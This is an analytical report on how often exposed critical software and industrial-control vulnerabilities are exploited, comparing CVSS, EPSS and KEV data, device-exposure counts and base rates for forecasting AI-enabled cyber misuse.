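# Why exposed critical vulnerabilities often go unexploited, and what that implies for AI forecasts

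## What counts as an exposed, critical and exploited vulnerability?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or stopping a machine. Companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of these flaws a year, with severity scores, and nobody ever reports an attack on most of them. According to the security company Black Kite, more than 48,000 were published in 2025, and attackers used roughly 800 of those. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built on the same public records, add up to just under 4,000 flaws rated "critical", the top severity band, for that year. So even if all 800 were critical, about four in five critical flaws had no known attack.

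Owners often leave such flaws in place for years. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) reports 68,243 industrial devices that answer anyone on the public internet, found with the device search engine Shodan. About 1,200 were MicroLogix 1400s running outdated firmware. The MicroLogix 1400 is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates pumps, valves and machines. The outdated firmware has a flaw that may let a stranger run their own code on the controller. The flaw had been public knowledge for more than seven years, since January 2018.

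Forecasters of AI misuse care about this record because they often argue that if a model makes an attack possible, someone will carry it out. Published software flaws are a large body of evidence on how often people carry out possible attacks. That evidence is still changing, and SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026.

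### Numbers and scores

A published vulnerability gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The one in the MicroLogix 1400 is CVE-2017-16740. The product's vendor or a security organisation assigns the number and writes a short description. The number does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is.

Most people judge whether a vulnerability is critical by its score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is critical. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts of the score. One part reflects how easy the attack is technically, based on whether it works over a network, how complicated it is, and whether a user has to be tricked into helping. The other reflects whether a successful attacker could read the system's data,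 alter it, or stop the system from working.

"Critical" therefore means, roughly, that an attack could do great damage and would face few technical obstacles. The rating doesn't depend on whether anyone has a reason to attack. Many people look up these scores in the National Vulnerability Database, which is run by the US standards institute NIST. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NIST's staff score only a flaw's innate characteristics and leave out the optional parts of the system that deal with current threats or a particular owner's circumstances. If a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, they assume the worst and give it a 10.0.

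Sources can disagree even about severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-16740* (2018), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the MicroLogix flaw a score of 10.0. *ICS Advisory (ICSA-18-009-01)*, from the US government's industrial security team, ICS-CERT, gives it 8.6, which is not critical. The scores differ because they are based on different assumptions about the damage. ICS-CERT counted only a controller that stops working, with no stolen or altered data, while the 10.0 is for an attacker who can also steal and alter any data.

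The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) separately estimates, each day, the probability that someone somewhere will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In 2026, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-16740* (2018) listed an EPSS score of 0.0017 for this flaw, or about one in 600, even though its severity score is ten out of ten. The two scores don't conflict, because one measures severity and the other measures likelihood.

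### Exposure, and control without a flaw

A device is exposed if an attacker can reach it, usually from the public internet. Exposure depends on how someone set up the network, not on the quality of the code. A MicroLogix 1400 with the 2018 flaw behind a properly configured firewall is vulnerable but not exposed to the internet. A fully updated one that a contractor plugged into a cellular modem is exposed, whether or not it has a numbered flaw.

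Web servers are meant to be reachable, but an attacker who can reach an industrial control system (ICS) may need nothing more to control it. ICSs are the computers that run physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. They are also called operational technology (OT), although NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) uses that term more broadly, to include things like building heating and electronic door locks. Early ICSs sat on isolated networks, and many of the protocols still in use require no password. Modbus, the most common protocol in Rodda and Mavroudis's scan, cannot check who sent a command, and neither can older Siemens controllers. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, according to CISA guidance that MeriTalk reported in February 2026, but many operators have never adopted them.

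An attacker who reaches such a controller can send it instructions without using an exploit. In 2024 the FrostyGoop malware cut off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings by injecting Modbus commands, as Rodda and Mavroudis recount. Two years later attackers linked to Iran used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to misconfigured PLCs in the United States, according to FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The owner may not know that a controller is online. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reported that hundreds of water controllers were open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utility realising.

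This makes counts of CVEs and exposed devices unreliable measures of danger. CVE counts miss much of what an outsider can do to a plant. Counts of exposed devices include decoys and some real devices that nobody could do much with.

### What counts as exploitation

An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Exploitation in the wild is the use of a vulnerability against a real target. It does not include a researcher taking over a controller in a laboratory, or Shodan contacting a controller and recording its firmware version.

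CISA keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the CISA KEV list (the company VulnCheck keeps a larger one). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires that a listed flaw have a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear remedy for owners, such as a vendor update. Failed attempts count as exploitation if the attacker meant to succeed, but scanning, research and published demonstration code do not.

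The requirement of a CVE number matters a great deal for industrial systems, because an attack that doesn't rely on a numbered flaw can't add an entry to the list, however much damage it causes.

Some of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put online to record who attacks them and how. For 13 months, Michael Dodson, Mikael Vingaard and Alastair Beresford ran a network of imitation industrial devices with internet addresses in more than 20 countries. They logged 80,000 interactions, nine of which clearly made malicious use of an industrial protocol, according to *Three Paper Thursday*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

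Nine in 80,000, or about one in 9,000, is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point. Here the comparable cases, called the reference class, are contacts with decoys, and many of those were scans. The figure therefore doesn't give the odds that a real pumping station will be attacked this year. If scanners doubled their activity, the rate would drop by nearly half even if attackers changed nothing.

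### From flaw to harm

For a flaw to hurt anyone, a whole series of things has to go right for the attacker.

For an attack to work, the flaw must exist and the attacker must be able to reach it. In the MicroLogix 1400, the flaw is a buffer overflow. The firmware copies incoming data into a fixed block of memory without checking that it will fit, and the excess can overwrite neighbouring memory, possibly with instructions chosen by the sender. Reaching the flaw looks easy for the 1,200 exposed units, though Rodda and Mavroudis inferred its presence from the firmware versions the devices reported and did not try the attack.

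Next, someone has to write or obtain a working exploit. ICS-CERT knew of no public exploit for this flaw when it published its advisory. Developing one generally means buying test equipment, and Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that expense as one possible reason for attackers' lack of interest. Another is that industrial equipment is so varied that a given exploit might work on only a few hundred devices.

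An attacker also has to want to exploit the vulnerability, and motive can change much faster than the technical conditions. The FBI and CISA judged that the Iranian-linked campaigns had escalated, probably in response to the hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel, and this could happen without any change to the controllers.

An exploitation attempt fails if the owner has installed the update or if the target is a honeypot. Even a successful intrusion may do no damage, because many plants have separate safety systems or staff who can run the process by hand. In the 2026 campaign, the FBI and CISA reported operational disruption and financial loss in only "a few cases", although the intruders' changes had disabled alarms and shutdown logic. However, the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026)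 lists effects that include flooding and a loss of water pressure, which could let untreated ground water seep into the pipes.

As a formula, for a flaw that is known to exist:

P(harm) = P(reachable) × P(exploit available) × P(someone tries) × P(attempt works) × P(damage follows)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If every step had a 50% chance (an invented figure to show the arithmetic), the probability of all of them happening would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. CVSS covers how technically easy the attack is and how much damage it would do, but mostly leaves out the steps in between, so a vulnerability with a critical score can have almost any probability of causing harm.

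A stronger motive can raise several factors at once, because a government that badly wants to get in will pay for an exploit or look for another route. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the factors separately and treat them as fixed. Attackers also don't need an exploit when a protocol requires no password. On the same invented odds, that alone doubles the chance of harm to 1 in 16.

### Three rates that people confuse

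"Most vulnerabilities are never exploited" is a statement about flaws. We can't infer from it how safe a device or a country is, though people often interpret it that way.

The share of flaws that attackers ever use was a little under 2% for 2025, according to Black Kite's figures. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it on one machine or a million. The share also depends on how many flaws people find and publish. Epoch AI counted 4,235 new CVE numbers in October 2025 and 17,004 in October 2026, after AI models that look for flaws had come into use. If attackers had used the same number of flaws from each month's total, the share would have fallen by three quarters without anyone being safer.

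The owner of a water plant wants to know how often devices like theirs are attacked. The measure for that is attacks per device per year, and it depends heavily on which devices are counted. CISA's count of a hundred-odd attacked water systems in July 2026 is a tiny fraction of all the industrial equipment in the world, but it looks like a very high rate for a single month when compared with the hundreds of exposed water controllers that Udinmwen reported. The second comparison is only suggestive, because the two counts come from different months and probably different methods. Any attacks in which the attackers just connected with the maker's own software would not be included in the share of flaws exploited.

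A government mostly wants to know how often society suffers a serious attack. A risk that is tiny for each device can add up to near certainty across many devices. If each of 70,000 exposed devices had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked in a given year, the expected number of attacks would be seven, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^70,000, or about 99.9%.

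That calculation treats the attacks as independent, but they come in campaigns. One that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices, according to the FBI and CISA, all made by one company, Unitronics. A more realistic pattern is a run of quiet years followed by a very bad month, so an average over the quiet years alone will be too low. How many of the attacks turn out to be serious depends on the last step of the chain, where a plant's safety systems and the people on shift can matter more than anything in the CVE record.

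## What share of vulnerabilities is ever exploited, and how well can it be predicted?

Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that attackers ever use differ by a factor of about six. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), produced with FIRST, an international association of security response teams, found exploitation activity for 13,807 of the 237,687 flaws with CVE numbers at the end of May 2024, or just under 6%. VulnCheck puts the confirmed share at 1% for 2025 (Bettini, 2026, *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

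All three figures can be right, because they rest on different evidence of exploitation and allow attackers different amounts of time.

### What the figures count

The 6% is roughly the share of vulnerabilities that someone has tried to exploit at least once where a sensor could record it. The figure comes from the data behind EPSS. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies such as Fortinet and GreyNoise collect these data with honeypots and intrusion detection systems, most of which compare network traffic with stored patterns of known attacks. A match counts as exploitation even if the attack failed or the machine never had the flaw. A researcher's probe can count too, because the data don't distinguish it from a criminal's, although Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity.

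Many exploited flaws are used against very few organisations. Cyentia Institute found that attacks on half of the exploited flaws never showed up at more than one in 5,000 organisations, and that fewer than 5% of the flaws were attacked at more than one in ten. Attacks also stop and start. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 14,000 exploited flaws had any recorded activity in 2023.

VulnCheck's list depends on somebody reporting an attack on a particular flaw. According to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), the list gained 884 flaws in 2025, and 118 different sources were the first to report at least one of them. Some of those sources also run sensor networks, so VulnCheck's method partly overlaps with Cyentia's. CISA's KEV list gained only 245 flaws that year. It is narrower by design, since it covers products that matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure. In December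 2024 it held 1,228 flaws, or about 0.5% of all those published, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from NIST and CISA.

The flaws behind the 6% also had more time to be exploited. Many had been public for years, and some for decades, whereas those behind the 1% had been public for about six months on average by the end of 2025. About 420 of VulnCheck's 884 additions (47.7%) had 2025 identifiers, which is 0.9% of the 48,000 flaws published that year. Black Kite's count of roughly 800 for 2025 is close to VulnCheck's total for flaws of all ages, so the two companies may differ mainly in whether they include older flaws.

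The 1% will rise as more attacks come to light, but probably not to 6%. Half of the exploited flaws in Cyentia's data had their first recorded attack within 139 days of publication. If VulnCheck's flaws follow a similar schedule, the 1% would roughly double with time. An older dataset also suggests that time has a limited effect. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, tracked each flaw for twelve months after publication and found that 921 of 25,159, or 3.7%, were exploited. The 2023 paper set no time limit and found 6.4%. Most of the gap between 1% and 6% therefore seems to come from what each organisation counts as exploitation.

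Adding sensors also increases the amount of exploitation recorded. *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company that now maintains the model, reports exploitation activity for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month in 2025. The figure for December 2022 was just under 8,000. Part of the increase comes from a change of method, because the developers began counting malware and detections on individual computers between those dates.

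Forecasters can start from about a 6% chance that anyone will ever try to exploit a typical vulnerability, and a 1% chance that someone will publicly report an attack on it within its first year.

Exploit code is far more common than exploitation. VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 of the flaws with 2025 identifiers, more than a fifth of the year's total. Bettini notes that much of the growth in exploits was AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. Even if every exploited flaw was among the 10,480, about 96% of the flaws with exploit code had no known attack.

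### A falling share and a rising count

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. These figures imply that there were about 450 newly exploited flaws and 24,000 published ones in the earlier period, compared with 495 and 35,000 in the later one. The ratio of newly exploited to published flaws fell from about 1.8% to 1.4%, although defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with.

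The drop is weak evidence about what share of the flaws published in 2026 attackers will eventually exploit, because exploitation often comes long after publication. Suppose attackers exploit exactly 2% of all flaws, always one year after publication. If the number of flaws published each year doubles and stays there, the ratio of flaws exploited to flaws published that year falls to 1% for a year and then returns to 2%. Garrity also cautions that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with publication.

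Attackers seem to have become faster by one measure, the median time from publication to known exploitation, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. The number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, compared with 196 and 194 in the periods that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. The drop in the median must therefore come mostly from attacks that began between one and four months after publication. Part of the drop may also come from a wave of new flaws, which would lower the typical age of both possible targets and newly exploited flaws even if the risk for each flaw stayed the same.

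The make-up of the list has also changed. In 2025 the most common targets were devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. In the first half of 2026 a third of the additions were flaws in content management systems, which people use to run websites. Garrity connects the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 with security firms starting to assign CVE numbers to WordPress plugins on a large scale. One of these firms, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495. These statistics could hardly have included attacks on a plugin flaw before it had a CVE number.

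### How EPSS makes a forecast

The first version of EPSS is simple enough to work through by hand. Jacobs and colleagues designed it in 2019 to run in a spreadsheet, with 16 facts about each flaw, such as who makes the product, whether exploit code is public and how many web pages the CVE record cites. Each fact adds to or subtracts from a running total, x, which starts at −6.18. A standard formula then turns the total into a probability:

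P(exploited within 12 months of publication) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A flaw with none of the listed features gets a probability of about 0.2%. Being in a Microsoft product adds 2.44 to x, published exploit code adds 1.50, and the inclusion of that code in a ready-made attack toolkit adds another 2.00. With all three, x is −0.24, which gives a probability of 44%. The researchers obtained these weights by logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. In their data, attackers had exploited 37% of the flaws for which toolkits included an exploit, ten times the overall rate.

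In 2022, version 2 replaced the spreadsheet with a much larger machine learning model and shortened the forecast from twelve months to 30 days, because companies tend to plan their patching month by month. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe in detail, followed in March 2023. It uses 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including published exploit code, mentions on Twitter, keywords from the flaw's description, the components of its CVSS score, its age and the vendor's name.

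To train the model, the developers match these inputs with the sensor records. For each flaw and each day, the records contain a 1 if any sensor detected an attempt to exploit the flaw and a 0 otherwise. The training software builds a series of decision trees, which sort flaws by simple questions, such as whether exploit code is public. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The number of references in the CVE record was the most influential single input, though exploit code was the most influential type of input.

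The score is the probability that at least one of the sensors will record an attempt in the next 30 days, not the probability that a particular owner will be attacked. A flaw that someone tries to exploit every month might score 0.9 even if those attempts never reach more than one organisation in 5,000.

EPSS does not use the sensors' record of past attacks on a flaw as an input. When the developers tried including it, the model gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, which made it useless as an early warning. As a result of leaving it out, according to Mell and Spring, EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. They call the model "blind to past exploitation", which is a little too strong, because version 3 uses a flaw's presence on the CISA KEV list as an input. FIRST itself advises that direct evidence of exploitation should override the score.

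Version 4 of EPSS came out in March 2025, and the current version, 5, on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* says that version 5 covers more than 318,000 flaws and is better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities more closely match how often exploitation follows. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Version 3 scored 0.78 in December 2022, apparently on the same scale, but the flaws and sensors were different, so its higher score doesn't show that it was the better model.

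### EPSS against patching by severity

Two measures are standard for comparing ways to decide what to patch:

coverage = exploited flaws that you patched / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that you patched / all flaws that you patched

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and patches 200 of them. If attackers later exploit 50 of the 1,000, including 40 that the company patched, its coverage is 80% (40 of 50) and its efficiency is 20% (40 of 200). A company can get full coverage by patching everything, but few can patch that much. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which companies fixed only about 15% of their open flaws in a month.

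They tested several rules on all flaws published by December 2022, using the attempts that sensors recorded over the following 30 days.

| Rule: patch every flaw that... | Share of all flaws to patch | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| an attacker can use without an account | 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| has a CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| is in the top 15% by EPSS version 3 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
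| has an EPSS version 3 score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| is in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| is on the CISA KEV list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

Patching at random would have been about 4% efficient, so choosing the flaws with the highest severity scores was only somewhat better than chance. EPSS covered almost three times as many exploited flaws for the same amount of work. Patching from the CISA KEV list was efficient but missed 94% of the flaws that someone tried to exploit that month. Results for version 4 were similar. Empirical Security reports that patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing half of all flaws to cover about 75% of the exploited ones, while using EPSS could give roughly the same coverage by fixing 6%.

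These tests come from the developers of EPSS, and they are easier than they look. According to Cyentia Institute, most of the flaws that attackers use in a given month were also used the month before, and only a small share are new. Much of the model's success must therefore come from identifying flaws that have long been popular with attackers. A forecaster usually cares more about which of the flaws that aren't currently being exploited will be exploited next.

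Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a test closer to this in *Ties at the Top*. They took flaws published between mid-March and the end of December 2025 and, 30 days after each one's publication, excluded any that CISA had already listed as exploited. They ranked the remaining 38,368 by EPSS version 4 and by CVSS, and selected the top 5% of each ranking. In the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 (0.10%) to its list. The EPSS selection contained 16 of these and the CVSS selection 5, while 21 were in neither.

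For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS did slightly better than EPSS, with 4 out of 11 against 3. These numbers are too small to mean much, and so many flaws had a CVSS score of exactly 9.8 that the CVSS result could have been anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on how ties were broken. In the 2025 data, no tie-breaking rule could have raised the CVSS result above 9, so EPSS would still have led.

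Even in its better year, EPSS flagged 1,919 flaws to catch 16, an efficiency of 0.8%. The figure is low partly because the test used CISA listings, which EPSS was never meant to predict and which are much rarer than the attempts that sensors record. Still, the result suggests that the first serious attack on a new flaw is far harder to predict than the developers' figures imply.

Other critics look at the EPSS scores of flaws that attackers did exploit. Koscinski and colleagues found that 22.4% of the known exploited flaws they studied had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known. Some of these misses are unavoidable, since EPSS scores only published flaws and attackers often exploit a flaw before it is published. According to VulnCheck, 29% of newly exploited flaws in 2025 had been used by attackers on or before the day they were published. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*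 (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites another result from Koscinski's study, that only 19.9% of the later-exploited flaws ever scored above 0.5.

That second criticism is weaker, because even accurate forecasts will give low probabilities to some flaws that are later exploited. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a score of 0.1, about 100 of them should be exploited, and all 100 will look like failures to someone who checks only for scores above 0.5. A fairer check is calibration, or how closely the predicted rates match the observed ones. Jacobs and colleagues found a close match for version 3. They also report a Brier score of 0.016. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for exploited, 0 for not), so 0 is perfect. Low scores are easier to get when exploitation is rare, and giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

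### From 30 days to several years

A 30-day probability can give a false sense of safety when a flaw stays open for years. If the probability of exploitation in one window is p, the flaw escapes with probability 1 − p. To stay unexploited it has to escape in every window, so these probabilities multiply, just as they do across many exposed devices in a single year:

P(exploited at least once) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

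Five years contain about 61 30-day windows. If a flaw has a constant 0.1% chance of being exploited in each window, its chance of being exploited at least once in five years is 1 − 0.999^61, or about 6%. For the MicroLogix 1400 flaw, which has a score of 0.0017, the five-year chance would be about 10%. Hellsten and colleagues applied the same formula to 113 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers hit in 2015. The median probability rose from 0.03 for 30 days to 0.35 for a year. They assumed that each flaw's score stays constant, which they call naive.

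*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024) also used the formula to combine the scores of all flaws that stem from the same type of programming error. About 95% of flaws scored below 0.1, but for ten of the 130 error types, the chance that attackers would use at least one such flaw stayed at practically 100% for almost three years.

Mell and Spring's Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) metric uses past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw. For example, a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin, never had an EPSS score above 0.16 in any of the 20 windows they checked, but its combined probability was 0.70. Adding up the LEV probabilities of many flaws gives the expected number exploited. This was 1.5% of flaws published since March 2023, 4.7% of those published since February 2022, and 14.6%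 of all flaws.

Mell and Spring say that the metric's margin of error is unknown because no public dataset exists for testing it properly. They still treat its results as lower bounds, reasoning that EPSS scores are too low for vulnerabilities with a history of exploitation and that many older vulnerabilities lack scores for some periods. They also mention errors that could inflate the results, such as EPSS scores that are generally too high, or small errors that repeat from one window to the next.

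The metric is probably often too high, because its formula needs the chance of a first attack on a flaw that hasn't yet been exploited, and an EPSS score averages over flaws that have been exploited and flaws that haven't. Suppose that 20 flaws each have a score of 0.05 every month, and that attackers exploit the same one every month and never touch the other 19. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since attackers exploit one flaw in 20 each month. After 20 months they have still exploited only 5% of the group, but the formula gives every flaw a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of having been exploited.

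Real exploitation is somewhat like this example, since attackers mostly exploit the same flaws from month to month. The totals are also consistent with it, as LEV implies that attackers had exploited about 39,900 flaws by January 2025, almost three times the 13,807 that Cyentia had counted from sensor data in May 2024. Mell and Spring attribute the high estimates for older flaws to less accurate early versions of EPSS. Version 1 may have added another error, because Jacobs and colleagues describe its scores as the probability of exploitation in a flaw's first year, while the LEV formula treats every score as a 30-day probability.

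So the 6% over five years is probably an overestimate for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet, as long as its circumstances stay the same. But a new public exploit or a new motive to attack can raise the monthly chance at any time, and a calculation from today's score can't account for that.

### Industrial and medical products

EPSS scores for industrial and medical equipment may instead be low because sensors miss attacks on it. The sensors mostly sit where company networks meet the public internet, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them less suited to detecting attacks on industrial control systems and medical devices. Most of them can also recognise an attack only if somebody has written a pattern for it. A missed attack appears in the training data as a 0, the same as no attack. Because the vendor's name is one of the model's inputs, missed attacks can lead it to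 give low scores to a manufacturer's whole product range.

Another explanation from Hellsten and colleagues for the very low scores of devices in power substations is that criminals would find it hard to make money from attacking them. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes. The difference matters for a forecast. The low score may reflect a real lack of interest, at least among attackers who want money, but if the sensors are in the wrong places, it could stay low throughout a series of real attacks.

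EPSS also leaves out attacks that don't need a vulnerability with a CVE number. The MicroLogix flaw's score is therefore a reasonable forecast of what the EPSS sensors will record in the next month, but a poor guide to whether someone will tamper with a water utility's pumps.

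## How often are exposed industrial control systems attacked?

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers looking for attacks on exposed industrial control systems found almost none. But in July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 water systems in the United States. To calculate an attack rate from either finding, we need to know how many devices are exposed, and the usual counts range from about 60,000 to 180,000.

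### How many devices are exposed

Rodda and Mavroudis's 68,243 is one of the lower counts. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 hosts, meaning machines that answer at a particular address, in early 2026. Censys, like Shodan, scans the whole internet. The figure of 180,000 comes from the security company Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), which counts the addresses that Bitsight saw in each month of 2025.

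Much of the gap comes from the choice of protocols. Umbelino searched for 15 protocols, as did Rodda and Mavroudis, but their lists differed. Umbelino included Niagara Fox, which is used to control large buildings, and protocols for fuel tank gauges and backup power supplies. Rodda and Mavroudis left those out but included several manufacturers' own protocols and one used for ship navigation. Niagara Fox and Modbus together made up about half of Umbelino's total. When limited to the 13 protocols that Bitsight had tracked in 2024, Umbelino's total was around 170,000.

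Scanners also differ in what they recognise. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, compared three of them and found 54,770 Modbus devices in Censys's data, 33,036 in Shodan's and about 6,300 in data from Shadowserver, a non-profit. This gap was the main reason Shadowserver's total was 61,000 while the other two had more than 100,000. Counts from a single scanner also depend on the search method. Rodda and Mavroudis also used Shodan, but they had to search for many protocols by their usual ports or by typical words in a device's reply, so they probably missed devices with unusual settings.

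Some counts use a different unit. Censys found about 129,000 hosts in 2024, but its *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, and one host can run several. The security company Palo Alto Networks counted far more broadly and found 19.6 million devices and services on 1.77 million addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*.

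Counts of a single make vary just as much. After the attacks of July 2026, Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, compared counts of American hosts that identify themselves as products of Rockwell Automation, the maker of the MicroLogix. Censys reported 2,945 on 30 July, while Cheek's company, Flare, had 1,610. Nearly half of a sample of 434 Censys hosts were in runs of neighbouring addresses, often with identical software, probably because one site had several devices. Counting each run as one installation reduced the total to 285. More than a third of the Rockwell hosts that Censys found worldwide were cellular modems with a controller behind them. Flare's data also included 42 decoy controllers, which ran on rented cloud servers and all reported the same serial number.

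Many devices are also online only intermittently. Flare found 1,512 Rockwell hosts in the United States at one moment, after removing decoys, but 2,810 over a month. Cheek tracked devices by serial number and found that only 28 of 2,623 had changed address, so most of the extra hosts must have been devices that connect intermittently. A monthly count like Bitsight's would include such devices too, which may partly explain why it is higher than Censys's. Umbelino believes that addresses in this field change often, in which case a monthly count would also count some devices twice.

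Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that 1,600 to 2,100 separate Rockwell installations are reachable in the United States at any one time. This is well below Censys's figure of 2,945, but it is the better number for estimating how likely a site is to be attacked.

Many of the devices in these totals don't control anything most people would call industrial. Censys found that more than half of the roughly 40,000 exposed devices in the United States used protocols for building controls such as heating and lighting, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*. An attack on some of these might only make an office uncomfortably warm. The other 18,000 devices were more likely to control industrial equipment.

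The number of exposed devices is no longer growing quickly. Researchers' counts rose from about 8,000 in 2011 to 60,000 in 2016 and roughly 100,000 by 2020, but Censys recorded growth of only about 4% between 2024 and early 2026. In 2025 Umbelino warned in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* that exposure might reach 200,000 within a year, but the count peaked in January 2025 and then levelled off. A sudden rise in attacks in 2026 therefore can't be due to a jump in the number of targets.

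### How many industrial flaws attackers use

Exploitation is about as rare for industrial flaws as it is for software flaws in general. According to EmberOT, an industrial security company, 29 of the 2,203 high-severity or critical industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025 (1.3%) are on CISA's KEV list, compared with about 0.5% of flaws of every kind and severity. The industrial share could be higher because EmberOT left out less severe flaws and CISA gives priority to products that matter to critical infrastructure, so the difference isn't evidence that attackers prefer industrial products. The figures also give no reason to think that an industrial flaw is especially unlikely to be exploited.

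Dragos, another industrial security company, reported active exploitation for 4% of advisories in 2025. An advisory is a notice to owners about one or more flaws in a product. An advisory that covers ten flaws presumably counts as exploited even if attackers use only one of them, so a 4% rate for advisories is compatible with a 1% rate for flaws.

These small percentages apply to a growing number of flaws. Umbelino reports that CISA's industrial advisories had covered 1,853 CVE numbers in 2025 by 18 September, and that almost 30% of those flaws had no patch. At EmberOT's rate, about 24 of the 1,853 would end up on CISA's list.

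That number is of little use to an owner, because an attacker who can reach a controller can often attack it without exploiting a flaw. To measure how often people attack exposed controllers, researchers have to monitor both the devices and the people who might want to attack them.

### Four years of tracking real devices

In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) combined the first long-term study of exposed industrial devices with three separate searches for attackers. Mirai is malware that took over hundreds of thousands of routers, webcams and similar devices from late 2016. The researchers wanted to know why nothing like it had hit industrial equipment, although security experts had been warning of the danger for nearly a decade.

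The researchers used old scans by Shodan and Censys to follow more than 10,000 industrial devices between December 2015 and March 2020. They could recognise a device even if its address had changed, because many industrial devices answer a scan with a serial number or a name chosen by the owner. The devices were PLCs from Siemens and Allen-Bradley, a Rockwell brand, and building controllers from Tridium. The researchers were strict about what counted as a device. On one day in June 2019, Shodan listed 55,989 hosts on the port used by a common industrial protocol, but only 8,501 of them gave a proper answer in that protocol.

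More than 60% of the devices stayed online at the same address for years. The researchers saw firmware updates on only 1.8% of the Allen-Bradley PLCs and 0.5% of the Siemens ones over the whole period. Owners updated Tridium's building controllers more often (22% or 30% of devices, depending on the scanner), but more than 70% of the Tridium devices that Shodan found were running a version with a critical flaw that could give an attacker full control.

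People were still putting new devices with the latest firmware online in 2019, so the exposed systems weren't just old, forgotten machines. Nearly 60% of the Allen-Bradley devices were on mobile networks, which suggests that they were in the field and that somebody had put them online on purpose, to avoid driving out to them.

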